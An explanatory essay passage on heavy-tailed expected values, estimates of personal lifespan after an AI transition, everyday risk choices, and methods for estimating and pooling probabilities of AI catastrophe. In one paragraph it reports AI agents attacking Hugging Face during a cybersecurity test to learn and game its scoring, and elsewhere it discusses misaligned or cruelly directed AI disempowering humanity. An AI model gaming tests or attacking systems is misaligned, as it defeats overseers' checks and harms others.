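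Cirillo and Taleb urge caution about such reassurance because a modern war could spread everywhere, whereas an ancient war in Italy could not reach Australia. The essay argues in response that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000 without producing a fatter tail. Still, 32 years of past wars are weak evidence about a war unlike any of them. The two sides disagree about which part of the record to extrapolate from, and more data of the same kind may not resolve this.

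Applying these methods to lifespans is further complicated because there are no data to fit and the maximum is far less certain than the size of the world's population. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their limit from 7.2 to 9 billion people, the shadow mean rose by only 9%. The upper limits on lifespan in the previous section ranged from 10 billion to 100 trillion years. With the same exponent of 0.63, going from the lowest to the highest would raise the mean about thirtyfold.

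### The dismal theorem

According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", when nobody can agree on the maximum damage a disaster could do, the expected damage can become arbitrarily large just because people have to estimate how uncertain the future is.

Weitzman starts with a person who may be much poorer in the future because of climate change. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. How much more depends on a number called relative risk aversion, which he takes to be about 2. At that value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

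If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from finite evidence, and averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution. The two look almost identical in the middle, but the tail of Student's t falls only as a power law. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially, which is faster than any power law can fall. The expected value is therefore infinite for any finite amount of evidence.

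To make the expected value finite, Weitzman sets a minimum below which consumption cannot fall. He links it to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. The expected value then depends on the minimum, and nobody knows what the minimum should be. Weitzman argues that any other way of removing the infinity has the same weakness.

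The same mathematics applies to lifespans. Suppose someone collects ten guesses about lifespan after a successful transition, assumes that lifespans are lognormal, and uses the guesses to estimate both the median and the spread. If they allow for uncertainty about the spread in the way Weitzman describes, the logarithm of lifespan follows Student's t-distribution, and the mean lifespan is infinite. The mean calculated above, 56 million years, is finite only because the standard deviation was fixed at exactly two orders of magnitude.

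The climate economist William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that many uncertain situations do not meet those conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he derived a simpler version. If the tail for collapses in consumption is a power law, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if relative risk aversion is at least one plus the exponent.

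He then estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for the full set of disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, relative risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate some tiny risks of disaster when preventing them costs too much.

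Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, points out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of utility function. If that function gives absurd answers at the extremes, Weitzman says, the models' results depend on an assumption nobody has tested there. Nordhaus has the better case against taking the infinity literally. But a finite number put in its place may still depend mostly on an arbitrary limit, as Weitzman argues.

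Nordhaus's empirical reply cannot be made for lifespans, because there are no records comparable to those of economic disasters in 188 countries. But Nordhaus also argues that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroids, they should not influence the choice of policy, however bad they would be. That argument does apply to lifespans, and it resembles Thornley's argument about the coin flip at the end of time.

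Rare outcomes can also matter a great deal when the mean is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that the UN's climate panel calls "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of up to 5%. He notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, are also that unlikely. Ignoring the tail just because the most extreme calculations are unreliable would be a mistake. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when to trust a cost-benefit analysis.

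### When the tail runs in both directions

The extreme outcomes considered so far have all been good. A very long life could also be worse than no life at all, and a small chance of that can cancel or reverse a huge expected value.

The table adds a fifth outcome, a billion bad years, to the first section's worked example, which has a 0.1% chance of a billion good years. Bad years have a quality weight of −1 and all other years have a weight of 1, so each bad year cancels one good year. The new outcome's probability is taken from the 45% chance of death, which contributes nothing to the expected value.

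| Probability of a billion bad years | Expected value in QALYs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,361 |
| 0.05% | 500,361 |
| 0.1% | 361 |
| 0.2% | −999,639 |

At a probability of 0.05%, the expected value halves. At 0.1%, the two extreme outcomes cancel exactly, and the ordinary outcomes determine the expected value. At 0.2%, the expected value is about minus one million. The quality weight matters as much as the probability. At a weight of −10, the two extreme outcomes cancel at a probability of only 0.01%.

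We can't assume that very good and very bad lives cancel out in an expected value just because we don't know which is likelier. Their probabilities would have to match almost exactly. If the bad life were more likely than the good one by just over one in 2.8 million, the expected value would be negative.

If both tails are heavy enough, the expected value is undefined, not just uncertain. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which describes where the dot lands when a laser pointer one metre from an endless straight wall is aimed at the wall in a random direction. Half of the time, the dot lands within a metre of the point on the wall nearest the pointer, but it sometimes lands extremely far to the left or right. Positions to the right contribute infinity to the average and those to the left contribute minus infinity, and there is no single correct way to add the two.

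The average is zero, as symmetry suggests, if one counts all dots within the same distance on each side and then increases that distance. But if one always counts twice as far to the right as to the left, the average approaches 0.22 metres. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the average of 5,000 dots is exactly as variable as the position of one.

The Pasadena game, devised by the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, creates a similar problem with a coin. A player tosses it until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and loses the same amount if n is even. Heads on the first toss wins $2, heads on the second loses $2, and heads on the fifth wins $6.40. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series

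1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the series adds up to about $0.69. But if one counts two losses after every win, the same terms add up to about $0.35, and other orders can produce any total. Nothing in the game determines the order in which to add the outcomes, so the game has no expected value in the usual sense.

An estimate of lifespan has the same problem if the lengths of good and bad lives both have power-law tails with an exponent of 1 or less. Upper limits on those lengths make the expected value finite, but it then depends on both limits. Suppose a person is equally likely to have a good life or a bad one, each year counts as 1 in a good life and −1 in a bad one, and both lengths follow the power law with an exponent of 1 and a median of 1,400 years. If both limits are a billion years, the expected value is zero. If bad lives cannot last more than a million years, perhaps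 because people can choose to end them, the expected value is about 2,400 years. If the shorter limit applies to good lives instead, it is about −2,400 years.

### Checks on an estimate

To check whether an expected value depends on outcomes too rare or extreme for anyone to assess, one simple test is to calculate what share of the mean comes from the longest 1% of lives. That share is about 6% at a constant hazard rate of one in 1,400, 99% in the lognormal example with no upper limit, and 99.97% in the first section's worked example.

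Another check is to move the upper limit and recalculate. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that sets how far buildings must be from an earthquake fault. A planner might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include those with a chance of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the required distance soon stops changing, the remaining tail does not matter. If it changes a lot before settling, Nordhaus calls this "weak tail dominance". If it never settles, he calls it "strong tail dominance", and the calculation cannot identify a best policy.

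The next table shows the results of both checks for four distributions of lifespan. Any lifespan above the limit counts as equal to the limit, except in the log-uniform case, where the limit is the top of the range. The last column uses a limit of a billion years.

| Distribution | Mean if the limit is 1 million years | Mean if it is 1 billion | Mean if it is 1 trillion | Share from the longest 1% of lives |
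|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 1 in 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 6% |
| Power law, exponent 1, median 1,400 | 5,800 | 10,600 | 15,500 | 70% |
| Lognormal, median 1,400, two orders of magnitude | 119,000 | 4.3 million | 29 million | 85% |
| Log-uniform, from 100 years | 109,000 | 62 million | 43 billion | 15% |

Checking how much of the mean comes from the longest lives is not enough alone, and neither is checking how much the mean changes when the upper limit is raised. Under the log-uniform distribution, the longest 1% of lives account for only 15% of the mean, but raising the limit from a billion to a trillion years multiplies the mean by 700. Under the power law, raising the limit by the same factor increases the mean by less than half, even though the longest lives account for most of it.

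If the estimate comes from a simulation or from historical data, it also helps to divide the largest value by the total and track that ratio as the sample grows, as Cirillo and Taleb did for war deaths. If the mean is finite, the ratio approaches zero, but for war deaths it never settled near zero. This check cannot detect an outcome that has not yet appeared in the sample, such as the billion-year life with a chance of one in 2.8 million.

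They also calculate the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it. For lifespans, this is how many more years a survivor of a given age can expect to live. It stays the same at every age if the hazard rate is constant, but grows in proportion to age under a power law. With an exponent of 2, someone who had lived a million years could expect to live a million more. An estimator who finds that implausible should not use that tail.

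Finally, an estimate should give the mean alongside several quantiles, which are the values that given shares of outcomes fall below. For the lognormal lifespan with no upper limit, the median is 1,400 years, 95% of lives are shorter than 2.7 million years, and 99% are shorter than 63 million. The mean of 56 million years is therefore longer than almost all lives. Quantiles can also reveal mistakes about short lifespans. This distribution implies that one person in twenty would die within about nine months of a successful transition, which few people who chose it for its long tail would have intended.

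## Estimates for a person alive today, from optimistic to pessimistic

Published estimates for one person range from about a hundred extra years to billions. The people most worried about AI don't have the lowest figures. Jurkovic, for example, puts the probability of catastrophe at about two-thirds but still expects to live for billions of years on average. The estimates differ mostly because estimators make different assumptions about how long a good life would last, and because some don't count all of it.

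### Gooen's estimate and its revision

Ozzie Gooen, who made Guesstimate, used it to estimate what AGI would be worth to someone who cares only about their own future happiness. He considered only futures in which a single AI, or whoever controls it, ends up in charge of the world. He did not subtract the value of the life the person would have had without AGI.

His 90% interval ran from about −300 to 1,600 QALYs, with an average of 420. The interval must describe his uncertainty about the average, not the range of likely outcomes. In the model, a person has about a 99.7% chance of dying, which counts as zero QALYs, so a 90% interval for outcomes would start and end at zero.

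Gooen had expected a gigantic number, but hyperbolic discounting reduced it. In its common form, this method divides the value of a year t years from now by 1 + kt, where k is the discount rate. If k is 10^−8, a year a century away keeps almost all of its value and a year 100 million years away keeps half. Gooen's time horizon of six billion years would then count as about 410 million years.

A reader objected that Gooen shouldn't be 100% certain about discounting, since most people don't think a benefit matters less merely because it comes later. Gooen agreed and allowed a 1% chance that a rational selfish person would accept a discount rate of 10^−13 or lower, at which discounting hardly matters in his model. This raised the average from 420 QALYs to 100 million. He found it "kind of alarming" that something so minor could have such an effect.

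Nearly all of the new average comes from that 1%, so the estimate with almost no discounting must have been about 10 billion QALYs. Gooen gave a long, good life a probability of about 0.25%. A 0.25% chance of six billion years of ordinary quality comes to only 15 million QALYs, so each year must have counted as hundreds of QALYs on average. Gooen noted that it is difficult to say how many QALYs one person could experience in a year.

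He later decided that six billion years was far too short, because useful computation might remain possible for 10^2500 years. If k is 10^−8, the longer horizon makes a good life worth only about 1,400 times as much, because the discounted total grows with the logarithm of time. Without discounting, the increase is a factor of about 10^2490, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that discounting is a mistake would determine the expected value.

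The revision also undermines Gooen's conclusion that selfish people might be best off not worrying about AI risk, which he based on a good outcome being worth only about 1,000 QALYs to them. At that value, a year of work that raises the chance of a good outcome by one in a million gains the worker about 0.001 QALYs, or nine hours. If the value of a good outcome rose in proportion to the new average, the same work would gain the worker about 240 QALYs.

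### From a hundred years to billions

*How much should we value life*, by a web developer, gives several estimates. In the shortest, a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives an expected 10,000 years. The longer version, which gives 54,000 years, depends on the chance that a thirty-year-old lives to see superintelligence. It starts from a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2060, when that person would be about 70. It raises this to 60% because people live to about 85, to 70% because today's thirty-year-olds may live to 100, and to 90% because AGI might extend their lives to 150 before superintelligence arrives. The last step assumes some of the medical progress whose value the estimate is meant to measure.

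He then imagined a pessimist's reply, with a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence, a 10% chance that it goes well and a life of 10,000 years. That gives 100 expected years. At $1 million a year, twice his own figure, those years are worth $100 million, still ten times the customary $10 million. For the same three quantities, he finally settled on 60%, 40% and 100,000 years, which gives 24,000 expected years.

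One of his readers expected to live 300 to 5,000 years even without superintelligence, if anti-ageing medicine arrived in time. This estimate raises the baseline lifespan, not the lifespan that superintelligence might bring. The reader pointed out that someone with thousands of years to lose has less reason to accept a dangerous transition.

The simulation that gave its author a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved did not estimate a lifespan. But its author guessed that about 60% of people offered a very long life would accept it, which gave someone born around 1990 a 24% chance of living past 1,000. That chance alone contributes at least 230 years to the person's expected remaining lifespan.

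The same simulation put its author's chance of dying from AI at 35%. A 23-year-old man in Britain combined published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and put his own chance of dying from it over the next 30 years at 3.7%, compared with 5.3% from natural causes. The 35% and 3.7% figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. The first is more than nine times the second, but an estimate of lifespan uses the chance of not dying from AI, which differs only by a factor of 1.5 (65% and 96%).

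Jurkovic does not show how he reached billions of years. If the chance of utopia is 15%, as in his button example, the utopia would have to last almost seven billion years for the average to reach one billion.

His fear of pressing the button is hard to reconcile with that average. If his life continues as before in the 25% of cases where the button neither kills him nor sends him to utopia, pressing it is a bad choice only if utopia is worth less to him than five ordinary lives. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and that people might refuse even with $10,000 added. They could refuse because they do not value extra years equally, or because they instinctively fear death. One of Jurkovic's readers warned that people who invent a measure of value to match their feelings cannot then use it as evidence that those feelings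 make sense.

### Which inputs change the result

The table lists the estimates from lowest to highest. Jurkovic's 15% comes from his example of the button.

| Estimate | Chance of a long, good life | Length of that life in years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer, pessimist's inputs | 1% | 10,000 | 100 years |
| Gooen, first version | 0.25% | 6 billion, discounted | 420 QALYs |
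| Web developer, shortest version | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 years |
| Web developer, final inputs | 24% | 100,000 | 24,000 years |
| Web developer, first inputs | 54% | 100,000 | 54,000 years |
| Gooen, revised | 0.25% | 6 billion, with a 1% chance of almost no discounting | 100 million QALYs |
| Jurkovic | 15% | Billions | Billions of years |

A higher chance of a long, good life does not reliably mean a higher average. Gooen gives the lowest chance in the table, 0.25%, but his revised average is nearly 2,000 times the web developer's highest.

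The next table shows how much the expected value changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay the same. Lifespans run from Bostrom's 1,400 years to the 10 billion years the web developer considered.

| Input | Range | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Living until superintelligence arrives | 60% to 90% | 1.5 times |
| Superintelligence turning out well | 40% to 60% | 1.5 times |
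| Not dying from AI | 65% to 96% | 1.5 times |
| Value of a future year, in present years | 2.5 to 100 | 40 times |
| Chance of a long, good life, all steps combined | 0.25% to 54% | 200 times |
| Chance that discounting is right, in Gooen's model | 99% to 100% | 240,000 times |
| Length of a good life | 1,400 to 10 billion years | 7 million times |

People argue most about the first three inputs, which matter least here. Probabilities can still differ by orders of magnitude when an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several demanding conditions. Gooen's figure requires that the AI preserves humans, that the person lives to see it, and that whoever controls the AI keeps that particular person alive indefinitely. He thought these conditions needed separate estimates. Moderate changes to several inputs also add up to a large difference. For the web developer's pessimist, the two probabilities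 are lower than in the first set of inputs by factors of nine and six, and the lifespan is shorter by a factor of ten, so the expected number of years falls by a factor of 540.

### How likely long, bad lives are

Gooen's model includes the possibility that a person lives indefinitely in misery. One reader thought he gave this too low a probability. The reader argued that if the transition goes badly and a person still lives for a long time, their life is probably bad, because most environments that keep humans alive without being designed for their wellbeing would make them unhappy.

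Gooen agreed about such environments but thought it wrong to imagine picking one at random. He argued that an advanced AI would have little use for humans, so if it kept them alive, it would probably do so to make them happy. He drew an analogy with animals, expecting that once people have other sources of food, they will either kill all the animals or keep some in zoos, museums and protected areas. But the analogy also supports his critic, because people now keep billions of animals alive for reasons that have little to do with the animals' wellbeing. Gooen conceded that humans may be making things worse for animals in the short run. When the reader asked for the literature behind his view, he could not recall specific examples, though he said that people in AI safety seemed to share it.

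The probabilities in this exchange are not all consistent. The reader cited a 2.5 to 1.3 ratio of good to bad outcomes and took it to mean that humanity had a 66% chance of getting through the transition. Gooen replied that the model gave a person a 99.7% chance of dying, a 0.25% chance of a long, good life and a 0.16% chance of a long, bad one. These add up to slightly more than 100%, and they imply that 61% of long lives are good, not 66%. Both percentages describe only the few people who live indefinitely.

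The difference affects how bad the bad lives can be before they outweigh the good ones. If good and bad lives last equally long, the average under Gooen's probabilities turns negative once a bad year is about 1.6 times as bad as a good year is good. With the reader's ratio, it turns negative at about 1.9 times. Gooen's positive result therefore depends on his belief that the bad outcomes are less intense as well as less likely.

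A commenter on *How much should we value life* argued more precisely that long, bad lives are unlikely. To keep people alive against their will, an AI would have to be "anti-aligned", with goals aimed at human suffering as accurately as an aligned AI's are at human welfare. A small error in those goals would remove most of the suffering, just as a small error in an aligned AI's goals would remove most of the benefit. This is a good argument if an AI's goals are more or less random, because few random goals involve living humans.

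The argument is weaker if developers try to make an AI care about people and narrowly fail. The AI's goals would then involve living humans, and only its idea of what is good for them would be wrong. Jurkovic's readers suggested an AI that values attention from living humans too much, or one that drugs people to keep them happy. One reply was that making an AI care about humans at all is so hard that anyone who managed it could probably make it care in the right way. That may be too optimistic, since keeping people alive is much easier to specify than making their lives good.

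Humans could also use AI to cause the suffering deliberately. Another of Jurkovic's readers pointed out that an AI able to build an immortal utopia could also inflict endless suffering, and asked how many heads of AI companies anyone would trust with that power. The argument about precise goals doesn't apply here, because an obedient AI would only need to follow a cruel order.

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* observes that people may believe they could recognise such a future in time to escape it by ending their lives. A selfish person who believed this would treat the worst outcome as no worse than death and would accept more risk from AI. If escape worked nine times out of ten, Gooen's 0.16% would fall to 0.016%, and the average would be negative only if a bad year were more than about 16 times as bad as a good year is good. But escape is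 most likely to fail in the futures that matter here, where an AI is able and willing to keep people alive.

Nobody in these discussions has evidence stronger than an analogy. How much this matters depends on how likely a good life is relative to a bad one. Suppose good and bad years are equally intense and both kinds of life last equally long. If a good life is ten times as likely as a bad one, 90% of the value of the good lives remains after subtracting the bad ones. If it is twice as likely, half remains. The dispute changes the average by orders of magnitude or reverses its sign only when the two are nearly equally likely.

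### Who would receive the extra years

Most of these estimates assume that everyone who survives the transition can have the long life. A reader of Bostrom's paper questioned this, because rich people might keep the treatments for themselves, some countries might have no access, and treatments might take decades to spread. If half of all survivors lived 1,400 years and the rest lived the usual 40, the average would be 720 years. If only one in a hundred did, the average would be about 54, not much more than the baseline.

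Neither average would describe any particular person well. A wealthy person in a country that develops the treatments may be almost certain to receive them, while a poor person elsewhere may have almost no chance. Delay is also more dangerous for older people. The simulation's author, born in 2001, was very unlikely to die between the arrival of AGI and a cure for ageing, but many eighty-year-olds would die during the same wait.

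Wealth may matter even more after the transition. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* suggests that the money a person has invested when growth accelerates could determine their share of all resources for thousands or even billions of years. It also suggests that money could become worthless, either because everyone is dead or because society accounts for value in a completely different way. People whose work had lost all value could not bargain by withholding it, so their income would depend on law and politics.

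Access may be wider because many drugs are cheap to make once discovered, and governments that pay for old people's care could save money by keeping them healthy. These reasons are more convincing for a single course of treatment than for a life that depends on computers and backups, which someone has to maintain for as long as the person lives.

### Whether expecting 10,000 years makes driving irrational

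The web developer's calculation of the cost of driving contains an error. *How much should we value life* uses a risk of one death per 100 million vehicle miles and a value of $10 billion for a life, which gives a cost of $100 a mile, not the $10 in the essay. He assumes that a careful driver takes a quarter of the average risk, so the final figure should be $25 a mile instead of $2.50. He thought $2.50 was starting to seem reasonable because it was similar to the price of an Uber, but at $25 a mile, a ten-mile trip would cost $250.

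Counting losses in years of life avoids having to put a price on life. *How to survive until AGI* measures risks in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of dying. It counts one micromort for every 250 miles by car and one for every 6,000 miles by train. Someone who drives 250 miles a week takes on about 50 micromorts a year. Multiplying that risk by the person's expected remaining years of life gives the expected number of years lost from a year of driving.

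| Expected further life | Expected life lost through a year's driving |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 18 hours |
| 1,000 years | 18 days |
| 10,000 years | 6 months |
| 54,000 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 billion years | 50,000 years |

If life without a car is 5% worse, giving up driving is worthwhile for anyone who expects to live more than 1,000 years. For someone who expects to live 10,000 years, it is worthwhile even if life without a car is almost 50% worse. Such a person should probably stop driving if they value each of those years as much as this one. Safer transport would still carry some risk but, judging by the train figure, the risk could be much smaller.

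The same result looks less impressive as a probability. Suppose a million people give up driving for 20 years, and each has a 10% chance of living 100,000 years if they don't die in a crash first. Giving up driving saves about 1,000 of them from a fatal crash, and about 100 of those go on to live 100,000 years. The average gain is ten years per person, but almost everyone gains nothing. The web developer calculated that eating indoors at a restaurant during the Covid pandemic cost him $400, although the meal had only about a one in 25 million chance of killing him.

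At $25 a mile, driving 250 miles a week costs $325,000 a year, more than most people could pay for long. A reader objected that someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying would not pay the same to avoid a 0.01% chance just because their life expectancy had risen a hundredfold. There are many ways to buy such small reductions in risk, and paying that much for each would bankrupt most people. The developer replied that the value of life after the singularity would overwhelm this effect, but that value doesn't give anyone more money to spend. Someone on a budget should buy the cheapest reductions in risk first, and may run out of money long before $25 a mile is worth paying.

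If wealth today determines a person's share of resources after the transition, the length of their life may not affect how much they should pay for safety. Someone with $100,000 invested who pays $25 to avoid driving a mile gives up one part in 4,000 of that share to avoid a one-in-400-million chance of losing the long life. A longer life increases both losses by the same factor, so it can't make a bad trade worthwhile.

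People may also not value remote years as their own. The web developer thought that he would be just as conscious and real at 100,000 as at 28, but at a trillion years he began to favour discounting and couldn't explain why it should start there. Gooen argued that people change over time, so someone who cares about their near-future self because it will resemble them may care less about their distant-future self. A reader replied that superintelligence could probably prevent such changes. Gooen also doubted that any experiment on discounting had asked people about living for millions of years. If only the first 1,000 years count, a 10% chance of living 100,000 years is worth 100 years, and the risk from a year's driving reduces expected life by less than two days.

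Most of the advice is more modest than giving up cars. *Singularity Survival Guide* calls car and pedestrian accidents the most underestimated daily threat and suggests ways to reduce the danger. *How to survive until AGI* warns first against hard drugs, since daily heroin use carries about 20,000 micromorts a year, and then against mountaineering, at around 200 for a typical outing. It counts only about a fifth of the usual risk of smoking, because it assumes that AGI will arrive within 20 years and that medicine can then prevent the later harm. A commenter on *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century* who had once taken the prospect of a nearly infinite lifespan seriously ate fewer refined carbohydrates and exercised more, mainly to protect their brain. They later cared less about preserving themselves, partly because they came to feel as much compassion for others as for their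 future self.

Cryonics is harder to assess. *How to survive until AGI* gives someone born around 2000 a 2% chance of dying before AGI, a 25% chance that their brain is then mostly intact, and a 10% chance that a utopia comes about and they are revived. Multiplying these gives one in 2,000, so not signing up carries a risk of 500 micromorts. A reader pointed out that comparing this with the risk from driving was unfair, because driving less also leads to a long life only if there is a utopia, and the author agreed. If the whole 10% is the chance of a utopia, it should be left out of the comparison, and the risk of not signing up is 5,000 micromorts, as much as driving 1.25 million miles. If the 10% is partly doubt about whether anyone can revive a frozen brain, the risk is between the two figures. It would be higher for older people, who are more likely to die before AGI.

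## How high and low probabilities of catastrophe are reached

Published estimates of the probability that advanced AI will end in catastrophe range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, more than 95% for the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people count only extinction as catastrophe, while others include a permanent loss of human power over the future. They estimate the probability by reasoning about how AI systems work, multiplying the probabilities of several steps leading to catastrophe, looking at how often similar events ended badly, or averaging what experts believe.

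### Arguments from how AI systems work

The case for a very high probability starts with how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules by hand, and a good score does not show what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that engineers cannot inspect such a system's plans, that nothing stops its abilities at the human level, and that the goals set in training will not be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they conclude that if labs build superhuman AI with present methods, "everyone dies".

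That conclusion is conditional, so someone can accept it and still hope that governments or companies will stop in time. It also assumes that an AI with goals nobody chose would have reason to kill people, and that people could not prevent it. The evidence for the earlier steps is better. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to trick it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. AI systems can clearly pursue a goal by means their developers never intended, but this does not come close to showing that they would kill everyone.

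Optimists can cite the same incident, because people reacted to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Two months after the attack, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this is not enough, because the companies could stop on their own.

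None of these arguments produces a probability. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

### Chains of conditional probabilities

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to divide the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

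*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, adapts Carlsmith's steps to estimate a different probability, that of an out-of-control AGI causing a catastrophe, given that someone invents AGI. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. In the table, an aligned AGI is one that does what its developers intend.

| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
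|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

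The product is 18.7%. When the author asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Breaking almost any outcome into a chain of required steps can make it look unlikely. If catastrophe requires six steps and each is 80% likely, the risk is 26%. But a pessimist can list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and if each is 80% likely, the risk is 74%. A consistent forecaster would get the same risk from both chains, so writing out both is worthwhile.

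The author then simulated how the respondents' disagreement affected the estimated risk. Each of the 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in about one in twenty. Low answers have a large effect because later answers cannot raise the product. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a risk of about 1%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

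The essay's headline figure is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, about 1.6%. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so results near zero pull it down sharply. (The author later explained that this one used odds, which the next part describes.)

A reader objected that an expected value requires the arithmetic mean. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to toss. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance of heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is 9.9%, and anyone who offered bets on heads at those odds would lose money on average.

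The objection is right about expected value. The computer picked the answer to each step independently, so the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks should equal the product of the average answers, 18.7%, apart from random error. The simulation therefore does not lower the expected risk, and the drop to 1.6% comes entirely from using a different mean. The essay's method comes from a paper on why we see no aliens, where it was used for a different question. The chance that there are no alien civilisations can be high even if the average number is large. But the essay's simulation already produces probabilities, and their average is the probability a person should use when betting.

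The author put little weight on the 1.6% and thought the spread of the results mattered more. If some plausible worlds are quite safe and others extremely dangerous, it is worth finding out which kind we live in. Based on the survey, the most informative question appeared to be whether people could contain a misaligned AGI.

### Pooling forecasts that disagree

The same choice between means arises whenever forecasters disagree. Suppose three of them put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, 5% and 0.1%.

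| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 2.9% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The three odds here are 1, 0.053 and 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.0375, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be right. In that case, the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. For example, a bet might win $80 or lose $20, with a true chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The geometric mean of odds gives about a 9% chance of winning, which implies an average loss of about $11. The arithmetic mean gives the correct chance, 25%, at which the bet gains $5 on average.

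The case for the geometric mean of odds is that all three forecasters may be partly right. Each may have seen different evidence, and evidence multiplies odds. For example, a test result that is ten times as likely when a disease is present as when it is absent multiplies the odds of the disease by ten. The arithmetic mean barely reflects how strong the evidence for a low forecast is. If the most optimistic forecaster moves from 0.1% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.03 percentage points.

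However, the same change cuts the geometric mean of odds from 3.6% to less than 0.04%. One overconfident optimist can therefore lower the pooled risk a hundredfold. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled risk zero, so the survey's author changed answers of 0% to 1%.

The geometric mean of probabilities is easy to calculate and shows the typical order of magnitude. But it gives a 2.9% chance of catastrophe and, when applied to the probabilities of no catastrophe, a 78% chance that none occurs. The two should add up to 100%, as they do when calculated from the geometric mean of the odds.

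The reader who made the coin objection suggested pooling the experts' answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. This division is sensible because the first step is used to form beliefs and the second to choose how to act on them. Someone must still judge whether the experts are equally well informed.

### Reference classes

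A forecaster can also begin with how often similar events have ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several such groups of events, called reference classes, and found that they support a probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in six. His averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines the classes. These are his figures for three of them:

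| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more intelligent one arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that seemed to threaten humanity | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

AGI could belong to different reference classes. If its intelligence is what makes it dangerous, the best comparison is the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out. If AGI is just one more thing that people say could end humanity, the comparison is with asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism. The arithmetic mean probability for the first class is about 1,200 times that for the second. A forecaster cannot tell from frequencies alone which similarity matters, and so still needs an argument about how AI works.

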